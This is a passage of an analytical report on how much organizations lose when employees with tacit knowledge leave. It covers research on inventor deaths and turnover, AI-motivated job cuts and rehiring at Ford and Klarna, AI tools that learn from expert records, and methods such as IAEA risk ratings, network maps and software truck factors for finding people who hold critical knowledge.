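The losses grew gradually, whereas grief or an interrupted project would probably have done the most harm at first. To check whether the death had disrupted the whole firm, Jaravel and colleagues looked at inventors with the same employer who had never shared a patent with the person who died. They also looked at people who had worked with the dead inventor's collaborators but never with the inventor. They found nothing in either group that could account for the decline, which was largest among the dead inventor's closest collaborators.

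Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss to *team-specific capital*, meaning skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only in a particular working relationship. This overlaps with tacit knowledge and with the directories in transactive memory. Their tests favoured the explanation that two people become more valuable to each other as they work together over the explanation that some pairs are a good match from the start, so a company can't buy that value by hiring someone equally talented.

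Much of the 15% decline comes from patents the survivors could no longer produce with the person who died. When the researchers excluded joint patents with that person, the decline was much smaller, although the survivors' other work also suffered. Part of the loss is therefore the partner's own contribution, which a good replacement might have supplied but evidently did not.

The same kind of study in Germany produced a different picture. Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022), in *Filling the Gap*, studied the unexpected deaths of 845 inventors, none older than 60, who had been working full time until shortly before they died. Their collaborators went on to file about 2% fewer patents a year, around a third of the effect that Jaravel and colleagues had found over the same number of years. The average concealed a sharp division:

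| Surviving collaborators | Change in patents per year | Change in patents weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| All | −2.0% | −2.4% |
| With a different employer | −4.7% | −6.0% |
| With the same employer as the person who died | +0.2% | +0.5% |

The small increases in the last row are well within the margin of error. Surprisingly, collaborators who had worked in the same company as the dead inventor did best. Poege and colleagues suggest that the employer needed someone to carry on the inventor's projects, so the remaining collaborators could bargain for more resources or better conditions. These collaborators were more likely than the comparison group to be promoted within a year, mostly when the inventor had held a senior post, and less likely to leave in the first six months. The researchers couldn't observe any bargaining, and another explanation is that collaborators in the same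 company had already learned more of what the inventor knew.

In either case, the German result shows that a company can sometimes contain the damage among the remaining employees. The figures leave out the patents the dead inventor would have filed, so they don't show that the company lost nothing. A company that dismisses someone to save money is also in a different position, since it usually doesn't plan to give the remaining employees more resources.

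*How Substitutable Are Workers?*, by Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining, extends this approach beyond inventors. They studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany, mainly in small firms, where the effect of one person's absence is easier to detect. For several years after a death, the remaining workers were, on average, paid more and more likely to stay. If the firms could have hired an equally good replacement straight away, they would have had no reason to pay the others more.

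The pay gains went to colleagues in the same occupation as the person who died. When the firm lost a manager or a highly skilled worker, pay fell for colleagues in other occupations, which suggests that they became less productive without that person. The remaining workers' pay also changed more where few people outside the firm had the same skills. Jäger and Heining's results don't directly measure lost output, and a scarce skill need not be tacit. But they indicate that firms find some people hard to replace, even in ordinary jobs.

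Keeping a team together appears to protect some of what its members have built up. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, examines departures caused by the collapse of whole companies. US inventors who had depended on a team produced fewer patents after a bankruptcy, and those patents had less impact. Inventors who moved to a new employer with former collaborators became more productive. All of these inventors had been through a bankruptcy, so the upheaval alone can't explain the difference, although new employers may have chosen to hire the best teams intact.

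### Which people leave

Every departure counts equally in a turnover rate. The payments team would have a turnover of 20% whether it lost the technician or the colleague nobody consults. In a 2005 study of 38 restaurants in one chain, Jason Shaw, Michelle Duffy and colleagues examined where leavers had been in the staff's network of contacts. Restaurants performed worse when they lost people who had linked colleagues with few other connections to each other, and the overall turnover rate did not explain this.

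The finding supports the idea that a team can lose its informal channels when a person leaves. With only 38 restaurants, however, a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the result. Well-connected staff may also be the first to hear that a restaurant is in trouble or to find another job, in which case their departure would be a symptom of poor performance.

### Departures that did little harm

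In the mid-1990s, Illinois offered its teachers an incentive to retire early, and many experienced teachers left within a short time. *Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement* (2014), by Maria Fitzpatrick and Michael Lovenheim, compared schools by how strongly the programme affected them. Test scores did not fall and probably rose, most clearly in schools with poorer pupils.

The results of the teacher retirement offer are the best evidence that an organization can lose a lot of experience without a measurable loss of performance. One likely reason is that teachers work mostly in separate classrooms, so a retirement affects the teacher's own pupils much more than other teachers. Schools could also hire trained replacements, because most of what a teacher needs to know is the same in every school. And the teachers who accepted the offer may have been tired of the job rather than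 in demand elsewhere.

Test scores wouldn't show whether the schools had lost teachers who could calm an angry parent or who knew which families needed help. There is no evidence that this happened, and the result still counts against any general claim that losing long-serving staff harms an organization.

Departures may also do little harm where work is simple and standardized. Researchers found no significant effect of turnover in the wartime shipyards, for example. Ford may be another case. Turnover at its factories reached 370% in 1913 and fell to 54% the next year, after Henry Ford began paying five dollars a day. Moon and colleagues cite research by Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers, who thought the jobs were too menial for turnover to have cost Ford very much. Savings on hiring and training covered only about 6% of the cost of the higher wages.

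Moon and colleagues suspect that those savings left out the disruption to production. The jobs in the Chinese factory they studied were also simple, and in a simulation based on its records, a well-chosen pay rise cut variable production costs, including wages, by up to 21%. That figure depends on a model of how workers decide to quit, and nobody tested the pay rise in practice. But the harm found in the factory's records occurred even though the work was simple, so experts may not be the only workers who are costly to lose.

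### What makes a departure costly

These studies suggest that a departure does the most harm when people depend closely on each other's work, have learned to work together over a long time, and have skills the employer can't hire elsewhere. It does less harm when the employer acts quickly to support those who remain. By these standards, losing the payments technician would do a lot of harm.

Few of the studies bear on tacit knowledge itself. Moon and colleagues' 2019 paper does, because it compares lost experience with equal experience from elsewhere, and so does the research by Jaravel and colleagues on what collaborators build up together. The studies of bankruptcies and the restaurant chain add some support. The studies of company profits can show that layoffs often disappoint, but they can't separate the effects of lost knowledge from those of low morale, overwork or troubles that began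 before the cut.

All of these studies also measure things that happen often, such as tests on an assembly line, new patents or annual profit. The company needs the technician's most valuable skill only about once every two years. Suppose 100 companies each dismiss someone like her. With the figures used earlier, about 61 would have no failed batch in the first year and would each save $72,800. The rest would lose at least $400,000 each time a batch failed. Across all 100 companies, the expected losses would be $20 million and the savings about $7.3 million, but a researcher who looked at the typical company after one year would report that the dismissal had saved money.

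## Job cuts made for AI, and whether AI can hold the lost knowledge

If a company replaces people with AI that can do all of their work, it loses nothing it needs, even if those people never wrote down what they knew. When job cuts made for AI disappoint, lost tacit knowledge is only one possible reason. The software may have been unable to do even the documented part of the job, or the company may have accepted worse results to save money.

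By October 2026, US employers had cited AI for more than 120,000 job cuts that year, about 21% of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures reported in *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026). The figures rely on the reasons employers gave, and a company with falling sales may prefer to cite AI.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had brought in 350 veteran engineers over three years because its automated quality tools had not prevented costly defects. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Stan's (2026) *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* notes that the total also includes people Ford promoted, so it doesn't show how many former employees returned.

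Charles Poon, Ford's vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that AI would produce a high-quality product if it was just given the design requirements. A requirement specifies what a part has to do, but it may not record how earlier versions failed. The veterans now run compulsory weekly reviews to look for likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They have also reprogrammed the AI tools and are training younger engineers.

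Ford does seem to have lost knowledge. According to Poon, experienced people left before they could pass on what they knew to the systems meant to replace them. But Stan says Poon was vague about why they left. If they retired or took other jobs, Ford's mistake was relying on automation after losing expertise, not dismissing experts to make room for AI.

The software was weak at judging new designs but useful for inspecting parts. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford still uses an AI vision system in 33 plants, where more than 1,000 cameras check things like hose and electrical connections. A worker can look at a suspect hose and see at once whether the system was right, while it takes much longer to find out whether a new design will fail after five years on the road.

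Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality. How much the veterans contributed to that gain is unknown, because Ford changed so much else. In a press release, Ford (2026) counts roughly 300 veteran hires, but it also credits new leaders in about two-thirds of the senior posts in its industrial system, earlier work with suppliers and a complete overhaul of software testing. The release does not mention any failure of AI. Ford's largest improvement was in infotainment, where the new software tests probably helped more than reviews by hardware engineers. JD Power (2026) reported that quality also improved across the industry that year.

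The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, so it misses defects that take longer to appear, like those in the phones that Moon and colleagues studied. Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in America when it topped the ranking. Its executives expect recalls to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones, but they could not say when.

Cost is a simpler reason to think the hiring was sensible. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg. If each veteran cost the company $250,000 a year, all 350 would cost less than $90 million a year, and preventing 2% of the recall costs would cover that.

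### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced a customer-service chatbot in early 2024 and said it did the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. He said Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human.

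Klarna's reversal was small. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company had two new agents at that point, both freelancers who chose their own hours. A spokesperson said Klarna would still not replace employees who left. Klarna had also never stopped using people. It was outsourcing work to "the few thousand human agents" whom it hoped to replace with freelancers of this kind, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

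The Klarna episode shows little sign of lost tacit knowledge. Siemiatkowski blamed the company's emphasis on cost, and its 2024 chatbot was also limited. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tried it, it repeated the documentation accurately and soon passed him to a person. A current AI agent would handle far more of these conversations, so the episode is poor evidence of what AI can do in customer service now.

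Klarna's own figures do not obviously show a decline in quality. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, the company said customer service cost 40% less per transaction than two years earlier, with customer satisfaction maintained, according to Finextra's *Klarna on track to reach $1 million in revenue per employee*. This and Siemiatkowski's remark could both be true, because average satisfaction can hold steady if 95 customers in 100 get faster answers to simple questions while the other five are worse off. Alternatively, quality may never have fallen much, and Siemiatkowski may have been promoting a new service.

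### The cut that Klarna calls a success

Klarna's total workforce fell from more than 7,000 in 2022 to fewer than 3,000 in early 2026, and the company says higher profits let it raise pay by nearly 50%. Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, reports that Siemiatkowski expects to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year. At that rate, a company of 3,000 that replaced nobody would shrink to 1,920 in two years.

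Shrinking this way can help a company keep what its staff know. People leave a few at a time and usually give notice, so they can hand over their work, and the company can start hiring again if something breaks. Siemiatkowski also wants to keep the employees who deal with large retailers such as Nike and Shein, because he thinks those relationships need people. The drawback, as with a buyout, is that employees decide who leaves, regardless of what they know.

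It is harder to say how much of the success is due to AI. Klarna laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Klarna also cites revenue per employee, which rose 152% in two years, but that figure doesn't count outsourced agents as employees. Still, these reports contain no evidence that the company has lost a capability it needed. Much of its business is standard transactions that software already processed, and many of the jobs it gave up may have involved little rare knowledge.

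### What the rehiring surveys measure

Several companies have published surveys about employers who cut jobs for AI and then hired again. All three companies in the table sell products or services to employers who face such decisions.

| Survey by | People asked | Main result | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals who had carried out layoffs in the past year | 68% of organizations with AI-driven layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the roles | Help for laid-off workers in finding jobs |
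| Robert Half | 2,000 hiring managers | About 29% of companies had refilled roles they had eliminated | Recruitment |
| SHL | More than 2,000 adults in the US and UK | 51% of workers replaced by AI would want a substantial pay rise to return | Tests of what employees and applicants can do |

The Careerminds survey of February 2026 came closest to asking about lost knowledge. In it, 32.9% of HR leaders said their organizations had lost critical skills and expertise, according to People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire as 33% of companies lose critical skills and expertise*. More than half said the AI needed more human oversight than expected, and 20% said it had underperformed or failed. A "critical skill" could be tacit know-how or a skill the company could quickly hire again. Respondents most often named entry-level jobs as the hardest hit, and new employees have had little time to acquire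 knowledge that nobody else has.

In a Robert Half survey reported by TechSpot, about 40% of hiring managers thought AI could not replace institutional knowledge. This figure measures opinions about AI, not how many companies lost such knowledge. TechSpot also writes that companies rehired employees, but Bussewitz (2026), in the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*, says that managers had hired people to do the same or similar work. The difference matters because a newcomer can take over the payments technician's job without being able to recover a half-finished batch.

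SHL asked workers on what terms they would return, and their answers suggest that buying back lost knowledge would be expensive. It did not measure how often companies rehire. An executive at SHL, which sells tools for measuring what staff can do, also said that most organizations lack a reliable way to measure this.

In the Careerminds survey of HR leaders, only 8.4% would repeat the process unchanged, 50.3% would at least rethink which roles to cut, and 41.2% would take a completely different approach. These answers show widespread regret about how employers made the cuts, but not how many HR leaders regret cutting jobs at all. The 50.3% did not say how many jobs they would cut the second time, so the combined 58.7% in the first two groups does not show that most HR leaders would be willing to cut again.

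Bussewitz cautions that it is hard to know how common reversals are. Companies don't always announce them, so public cases would undercount them, but recruiters have a reason to publicize surveys that find a lot of rehiring. Gartner's widely repeated figure, that 30% of workers laid off because of AI will need rehiring by 2029, is a forecast (*Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires*, Tilo, 2026). Surveys of companies that made cuts also leave out those that adopted AI and kept their staff. In an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer-service leaders, only 20% had reduced headcount while adopting AI.

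### How AI could take over an expert's know-how

AI may still be able to learn what the departing people know, and this is the strongest defence of such cuts. Experts need not put their knowledge into words, because their work leaves records, such as chats with customers, changes to code and the outcome of each case. A model can learn from these which responses tend to succeed in which situations, and then advise other people or act on its own.

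Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a tool of this kind in a paper published in 2025. They had records of about 5,000 chat support workers, some of whom received the tool, at different times. The tool followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the worker could ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, using data on which conversations had gone well and which workers performed best.

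Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced and least skilled improved by around a third, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. Workers also kept some of their improvement during outages, when the suggestions disappeared, so they had evidently learned from them.

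This pattern fits the idea that the tool passed on the habits of the best workers, who had little to learn from it. Current language models are much stronger than the one behind the tool and could probably extract more from the same chats. The result suggests that a tool at the payments company could learn to answer many of the questions that colleagues bring to the senior technician. She helps with nearly 1,000 tickets a year, so if she answered in a chat channel instead of at her desk, the company would soon have a large set of examples.

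An AI model would have few examples of how to recover a failed batch. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on moderately rare problems, where workers had little experience but the model still had enough examples. The technician has recovered perhaps five batches in ten years, each in a different state and some on older versions of the system. The logs also leave out what she noticed before she typed her commands.

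### Rules that outlast the agents who made them

AI agents can also build up their own know-how. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of coding agents a way to turn repeated failures into shared rules. For example, if one agent changes how a program's parts exchange data and breaks the code another agent is writing, an agent can propose requiring a reviewer and new test results for such changes. If the proposal passes a check and is approved, the system builds the rule into the software that assigns work and accepts changes.

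To test whether the rules would survive turnover, the researchers gave them to new agents with empty memories working on a different product. Each condition had 30 runs.

| What the new agents inherited | Required behaviour that their software got right |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| The rules as text | 34.6% |
| The same text, with the rules also built into the system | 41.2% |

Written rules helped, and rules that the system applied automatically helped more. The same was true of the tools and procedures that managers changed in the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied. A company that wants to keep an expert's lessons should therefore build them into the process where it can, rather than rely on a longer manual for its agents.

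The experiment covered only lessons that agents had learned themselves, so it does not show that they can take over what a person has learned. The lessons were also mostly about procedure. Of the rules that came into sustained use in the main study, 87% dealt with reviewing and merging code, preparing releases or supplying evidence that something worked. Coding teams are also a favourable setting for this kind of learning, because every change leaves a record and the same kind of failure recurs often enough for an agent to notice it.

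### What leaves no trace

In *Academia x Industry* (2026), Lee, Zhang and colleagues at Meta, New York University and Stanford describe knowledge that chip companies keep in their engineers' heads. An engineer may know why a design can safely break a certain timing rule, or how to work around a power problem in one generation of chips. Colleagues used to pick up fragments of this through code reviews and mentoring, so the company lost it gradually when someone left. Lee and colleagues argue that once AI does the work, the loss becomes all-or-nothing. If nobody has recorded the knowledge in a form AI can use, "no amount of model improvement" can bring it back.

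A capable agent can rediscover some of the lost knowledge. The payments company's agent could read the source code, set up a copy of the system, stop test batches at thousands of different points and work out which restart orders would pay someone twice. It would get more practice in a day than the technician has had in her career. It could do this because the software will still be there after she leaves, and a stronger agent will be better at investigating it.

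The agent can't experiment on the rest this way. A copy of the company's software would not reproduce the bank's software, so the agent could miss the pause that the technician always leaves before a restart. Test batches would not show it which client will forgive a late payment, or whose word the night staff at the bank will trust. If the technician settled these matters by phone, the company may have no record of them.

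Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that companies replacing people with AI often overlook work outside the job description, such as sensing colleagues' moods, holding impromptu meetings and building trust. Some of that work is needed only because teams are made up of people, so a company with fewer employees may need less of it. The rest, such as keeping clients' trust, still has to be done.

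Partly capturing someone's knowledge can even make a bad cut look better. Before the company had any AI, dismissing the technician would have cut output to 320 tickets a month and raised the cost per ticket to $65. Now suppose an advice tool can handle 60 of the 80 tickets that needed her help. Leaving aside the price of the tool, the choices become:

| Who leaves | Tickets closed | Monthly pay | Cost per ticket |
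|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 460 | $28,600 | $62 |
| The technician | 380 | $20,800 | $55 |
| A colleague | 360 | $23,400 | $65 |

Dismissing her now lowers the cost per ticket, and a manager who tested the forecast for a few months would find it correct. The tool now does the part of her work that the ticket count measures, but the company still depends on her as much as before to recover a failed batch.

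### What changes after the expert has gone

A model trained on the technician's answers reflects her knowledge as of the day she left. If the bank later changes its file format, some of that advice will be wrong, and she won't be there to supply better examples. In the study of support workers, the best performers stayed in their jobs and kept producing new conversations to learn from. A company that dismissed them would have lost its source of good answers to new problems, even if it kept the tool.

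Agents can make up for this where results come quickly. If customers keep reopening a certain kind of ticket, an agent can see that its answer has stopped working and try another. In Du and colleagues' system, agents could also revise or retire a rule that no longer suited the work. With the payments batch, an outdated step could go unnoticed for two years until a failure exposed it, unless someone updated the test copy and rehearsed the recovery after every change.

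Agents can also help preserve knowledge before anyone leaves. Lee and colleagues advise companies to record constraints, assumptions and tests of acceptable work in machine-readable form. An agent could notice when the technician overrides its advice and ask her why while the details are fresh. That would draw out more than an exit interview, but it works only while she is still employed and has some reason to cooperate. If she expects to lose her job because of the recordings, she may explain as little as she can.

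### Who can still check the work

A company that hands work to AI still needs to be able to tell when the AI is wrong. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that it may lose this ability without noticing. AI produces plausible output, managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind that output, and the company hires fewer people. Rohde calls the managers' mistaken conclusion "capability masking". "Capability erosion" follows more slowly, as the people who understood the system leave and nobody trains successors. Routine work continues, but the company becomes less able to handle unfamiliar failures.

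Rohde's paper is conceptual and contains no new measurements. Its most concrete evidence is a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Experienced programmers working on their own large projects were 19% slower with AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now well out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant, because it shows that even experts can misjudge how much an AI tool is helping them. A manager who knows less about the work might do no better.

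This argument changes but still holds as agents improve. As errors become rarer, there is less reason to pay someone to look for them, and the people who do look get less practice. Brachet and David's ambulance data showed how much skills can fade without use. Lee and colleagues add that engineers cannot judge whether AI has made a good design decision if they have never struggled with such decisions themselves. Their paper sets out practitioners' views and does not test this claim, but the claim fits Ford's experience, where the people who improved the AI tools had been through many product cycles. Ford could find 350 such people, but an industry that stops training beginners may not have any to hire in 20 years.

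Some checks require more expertise than others. Any accountant can compare the bank's statement with the list of payments due and see that a client has been paid twice, but only after the money has gone. Judging a recovery plan before anyone carries it out requires either someone who understands half-finished batches or a realistic test copy to try it on. A second agent could also review the plan, and may catch mistakes that a tired technician would miss. But if both agents learned from the same incomplete records, neither will account for the bank's undocumented delay.

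The company may therefore still need someone who can check the recovery, but perhaps only for a few hours a month. It could keep the technician on a part-time contract and have her rehearse recoveries alongside the agent. This would cost much less than her full salary and keep her in practice.

### When replacement is worth the risk

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) offers a way to judge whether an expert is worth the cost. In its model, an organization gives a task to a person or an AI system, whichever costs less after allowing for risks such as unreliable work, breaches of regulations and damage to the company's reputation. Banerjee and Singh take as a premise, not a finding, that the cost of AI rises no faster with capability than the cost of people rises with skill. Under this premise, even highly skilled workers can be vulnerable to replacement, because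 their skill makes them expensive.

The payments example shows how the comparison works. The technician earns $23,400 a quarter. Suppose an agent could do her tickets and answer her colleagues' questions for $3,900. With the earlier figures, the company would expect to lose $50,000 a quarter from failed batches if nobody could recover them. If the agent fails at a share p of recoveries, replacing her saves money when

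3,900 + 50,000p < 23,400

This holds when p is below 0.39, so an agent that recovered more than 61% of failed batches would be the cheaper choice, even though she recovers all of them. A company that cares about more than expected cost, for instance because one botched recovery could bankrupt it, would demand a better record.

Banerjee and Singh also point out that the cost per user of training an AI system falls as more organizations use it. This favours AI for general skills that millions of companies need, such as writing database commands, much more than for know-how that is useful in only one company. Suppose it costs $60,000 to build the test copy, record the technician's knowledge and prepare the agent, and the work stays useful for three years. If 100 companies could share the result, each would pay $50 a quarter. The payments company has to pay the full $5,000 a quarter itself, so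 the agent is worth having only if it recovers more than 71% of failed batches.

Rohde's concern is compatible with the substitution principle, because the comparison is only as accurate as its numbers. If the company leaves out the $50,000, the agent appears to save $19,500 a quarter before setup costs, even if it can't recover a single batch.

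## Finding knowledge holders with scores and maps

The payments company can count the $50,000 a quarter that failed batches would cost only if someone there knows that the company depends on the senior technician to recover them. Employers try to find such people without waiting for them to leave or take a day off. They rate how hard each job would be to refill, map who staff ask for help and, in software teams, count each person's contributions to each part of the code.

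### Rating the risk of a departure

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large public power company in the United States, expected to lose 30–40% of its workforce within five years, mainly through retirement. TVA's *Knowledge Retention* describes the process the company began developing in 1999. Employees say when they plan to retire, and managers rate how critical each position is. If the retirement date and the rating together suggest a high risk, interviewers ask the employee and the supervisor what the employee knows. Managers then decide which knowledge to document, which to teach to others, and which to make unnecessary, for example by replacing an old machine that only one person can repair.

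The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends much the same approach to nuclear plants. Under the method in its *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017), managers rate each employee from 1 to 5 on two scales and multiply the ratings.

| Rating | When the employee will probably leave | What the position requires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented knowledge; 3–5 years to train; no ready replacement |
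| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical knowledge with some documentation or some duplication at other sites; 2–4 years to train |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important knowledge that is documented or that others on site have; 1–2 years to train |
| 2 | Fifth year | Knowledge covered by up-to-date procedures; less than a year to train |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common skills that new recruits already have |

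Immediate action is needed for employees with a total of 20 or more, such as having a successor shadow them. Employees with totals below 10 have the lowest priority. The payments technician's position rating is 5, but if she expects to stay another ten years, her departure rating is 1 and her total is 5. A clerk with common skills who retires this year also gets 5.

Multiplying the ratings helps a plant decide whose retirement to prepare for first. It is less useful to a company choosing whom to dismiss, because the company itself decides who leaves. Putting the technician on a layoff list would raise her total to 25, but only after the company had chosen her. Managers planning layoffs should therefore use the position rating alone. The IAEA partly does this by recommending a retention plan for anyone with a position rating of 5, regardless of when they expect to leave.

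The position rating depends on a manager's judgement, and the IAEA warns that managers tend to credit high performers with unique knowledge. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, plant managers worried about losing Ron, a systems engineer, until a closer look showed that two or three other engineers knew each of his systems nearly as well. Byron, a steamfitter foreman, had rarer knowledge. He could judge the corrosion inside a pipe by tapping it with a certain wrench and listening. TVA asked him to coach several colleagues and filmed him performing the tests.

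A small difference in judgement can change the result. Eskom's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management* (2024), a standard for the Koeberg nuclear power station in South Africa, derives the position rating from a grid of how unique and how critical the knowledge is. Suppose only one person has some undocumented knowledge about the site. The rating is 4, the maximum, if the manager considers this knowledge "very significant", but only 2 if the manager considers it "important". The plant must act when the position rating is at least 3 or the total is at least 11. With a position rating of 2, the total can't exceed 10, so if the manager chooses "important", the plant doesn't have to act even when the person is leaving next month.

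Neither TVA nor the IAEA shows that organizations using these ratings lose less knowledge than others. TVA described its results as preliminary after assessing more than 2,000 positions. The IAEA suggests completing more than 80% of a plant's retention plans as one possible criterion of success, but a plant could meet that target without checking whether anyone can still do the work.

### Santander's test for automating a role

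In July 2026, researchers at the Santander AI Lab, which belongs to the Spanish bank, published a protocol for deciding whether to automate a role. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, include a score for "tacit-knowledge erosion", or TKE:

TKE = 0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3·IR + 0.3·CM

Each term runs from 0 to 1:

- κ is codifiability, the share of the role's judgement that someone could write down as rules. It is high when the role needs little expert judgement, has few exceptions and is well documented.
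- IR is irreversibility. It rises with the years of experience and months of training the role requires, and is higher if only a few people have the knowledge.
- CM is criticality. It rises with the damage an error would cause and the number of other tasks that depend on the role.

Their example is a senior role that requires five years of experience and a lot of expert judgement, and in which errors have a high impact. The three terms are κ = 0.41, IR = 0.44 and CM = 0.64, so

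TKE = 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64 ≈ 0.56

This is below the threshold of 0.70, so tacit knowledge alone wouldn't stop the company from automating the role. The researchers also assume that TKE rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases and people get less practice. On that assumption, the role's TKE would reach 0.71 after five years.

TKE is one of five "gates" that a role must pass in turn. The others cover the net benefit of automation, resilience to failures, regulation, and the trust of customers and staff. A role that passes all five must also have a weighted average risk below 0.60. The researchers applied the protocol to four stylised roles:

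| Role | TKE | What decided the outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice entry | 0.00 | Passed every gate | Automate |
| Production incident triage | 0.08 | Resilience risk of 0.82 | Keep the human role |
| Coaching managers | 0.08 | Trust risk of 0.83 | AI assists, a person decides |
| Senior architecture review | 0.80 | TKE | Keep the human role |

Incident triage is the closest of the four to the payments technician's work. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe it as the last line of defence when production breaks, with no manual fallback. Yet its score is only 0.08, so they must have rated the impact of its errors as medium at most. Under their formula, even a fully codifiable role that needs no experience would score about 0.11 if its errors had a "high" impact. The role survives because of the resilience gate, even though the score meant to detect tacit knowledge is close to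 zero.

The technician's score would depend on who rated her role. Suppose two analysts agree that it requires ten years of experience, six months of training and the highest level of expert judgement. They also agree that 60% of her cases are exceptions, that few people have her knowledge, that one other task depends on her and that an error could be critical. They disagree only about the recovery document. The first analyst rates the documentation 3 out of 5 because it lists every command, and the second rates it 2 because following the list isn't enough. The first gets a TKE of 0.675 and the second gets 0.703, so only the second would keep the role on these grounds.

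Rodríguez Arias and colleagues admit that nobody has measured how often two analysts would agree on such ratings. In-house experts set the weights and thresholds by consensus, without fitting them to data on past losses. The researchers have begun to compare the protocol with earlier automation decisions but have no results yet. They checked that the outcomes in their four examples would stay the same if the thresholds rose by 14%, but this check does not cover errors in the ratings.

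The protocol is also not very useful for finding individual knowledge holders, because it scores roles rather than people. Whether a few people or many have the knowledge changes TKE by only about 0.03.

### Mapping whom people ask for help

A network map can reveal people others rely on, whatever their job titles. To make one, a company asks its staff whom they go to for help, or counts the messages they send each other. It then draws each person as a point and each helping relationship as a line.

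The simplest measure, *in-degree*, is the number of people who go to someone for help. If all four of the technician's colleagues name her and nobody else, her in-degree is 4 and theirs is 0. *Betweenness*, which the sociologist Linton Freeman defined in 1977, measures how much a person connects others. For each pair of other people, it takes the share of the shortest routes between them that pass through that person, then adds up the shares:

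betweenness of v = Σ (shortest routes from s to t through v ÷ all shortest routes from s to t)

The four colleagues form six pairs. If they deal only with the technician, every route between them passes through her, so her betweenness is 6. Adding a contact in the bank's technical department whom only the newest colleague knows raises the technician's betweenness to 9 and the newest colleague's to 4, while the other three stay at 0. A manager who looked only at in-degree would see no difference between the newest colleague and those three, and would miss the team's only link to that department.

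Rob Cross, Stephen Borgatti and Andrew Parker describe a similar case in *Making Invisible Work Visible* (2002). They mapped the executives of a petroleum company's exploration and production division and found that a mid-level manager, whom they call Cole, was the only link between the production staff and the rest of the group. The most senior executive was on the edge of the map.

If the payments company asked employees whom they went to for help last month, it would probably learn nothing about batch recovery, because no batch failed last month. It could instead ask whom they would call if a batch stopped halfway. Their answers would record part of the team's transactive memory, including its plans for rare events. Message data can't supply these plans and, like Xsolla's activity logs, miss help given in person. A simple count of messages also treats a request for a password like a request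 for a diagnosis.

Surveys have their own errors. In 1984, the anthropologist Russell Bernard and colleagues reviewed research comparing people's accounts of their contacts with records of what they had done, and concluded that about half of what people reported was wrong in some way. Koeberg uses a cheaper method, interviewing employees with high risk ratings. One of the questions suggested in Eskom's standard is who has the employee as their main or only point of contact. The answers depend on one person's view, and the plant does not have to interview anyone a manager has rated as low risk.

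There is little evidence that a map can predict how much harm a particular departure will do. The study of 38 restaurants linked losing well-placed staff to worse performance on average, but it did not provide a way to forecast individual cases. A map also shows only the links that people use now. Removing the technician would leave the four colleagues with no links on the map, but they could start asking each other questions the next morning. The harm depends on whether any of them knows the answers, so a company that finds someone with high betweenness still has to ask what that person knows.

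### Who wrote the software

Software teams keep unusually good records of who changed what, because Git stores the author's name with each change. Researchers use these records to estimate a project's *truck factor*, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave it in serious trouble.

*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) describes a widely used method. For each file, a developer gains credit for creating or changing it and loses credit when others change it. Anyone with more than 75% of the top developer's credit counts as an author. The algorithm removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, until at least half of the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. If one developer is the only author of 40 files out of 100 and another is the only author of 20, removing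 both leaves 60 files without an author, so the truck factor is 2.

Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers of 67 systems. Developers agreed at least partly with the algorithm's list of main authors in 84% of the valid answers, but with its truck factor in only 53%. The algorithm is therefore better at identifying the important people than at estimating how many of them a project can lose and still keep going.

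Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira (2017) report in *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* that the method gave exactly the right number for 71% of 35 systems. This figure is probably too high. Twenty of the systems were included because their developers had already agreed with the method's estimate, and seven because their developers had corrected it. The developers of the other eight answered without seeing an estimate, and the method was right for five of those systems.

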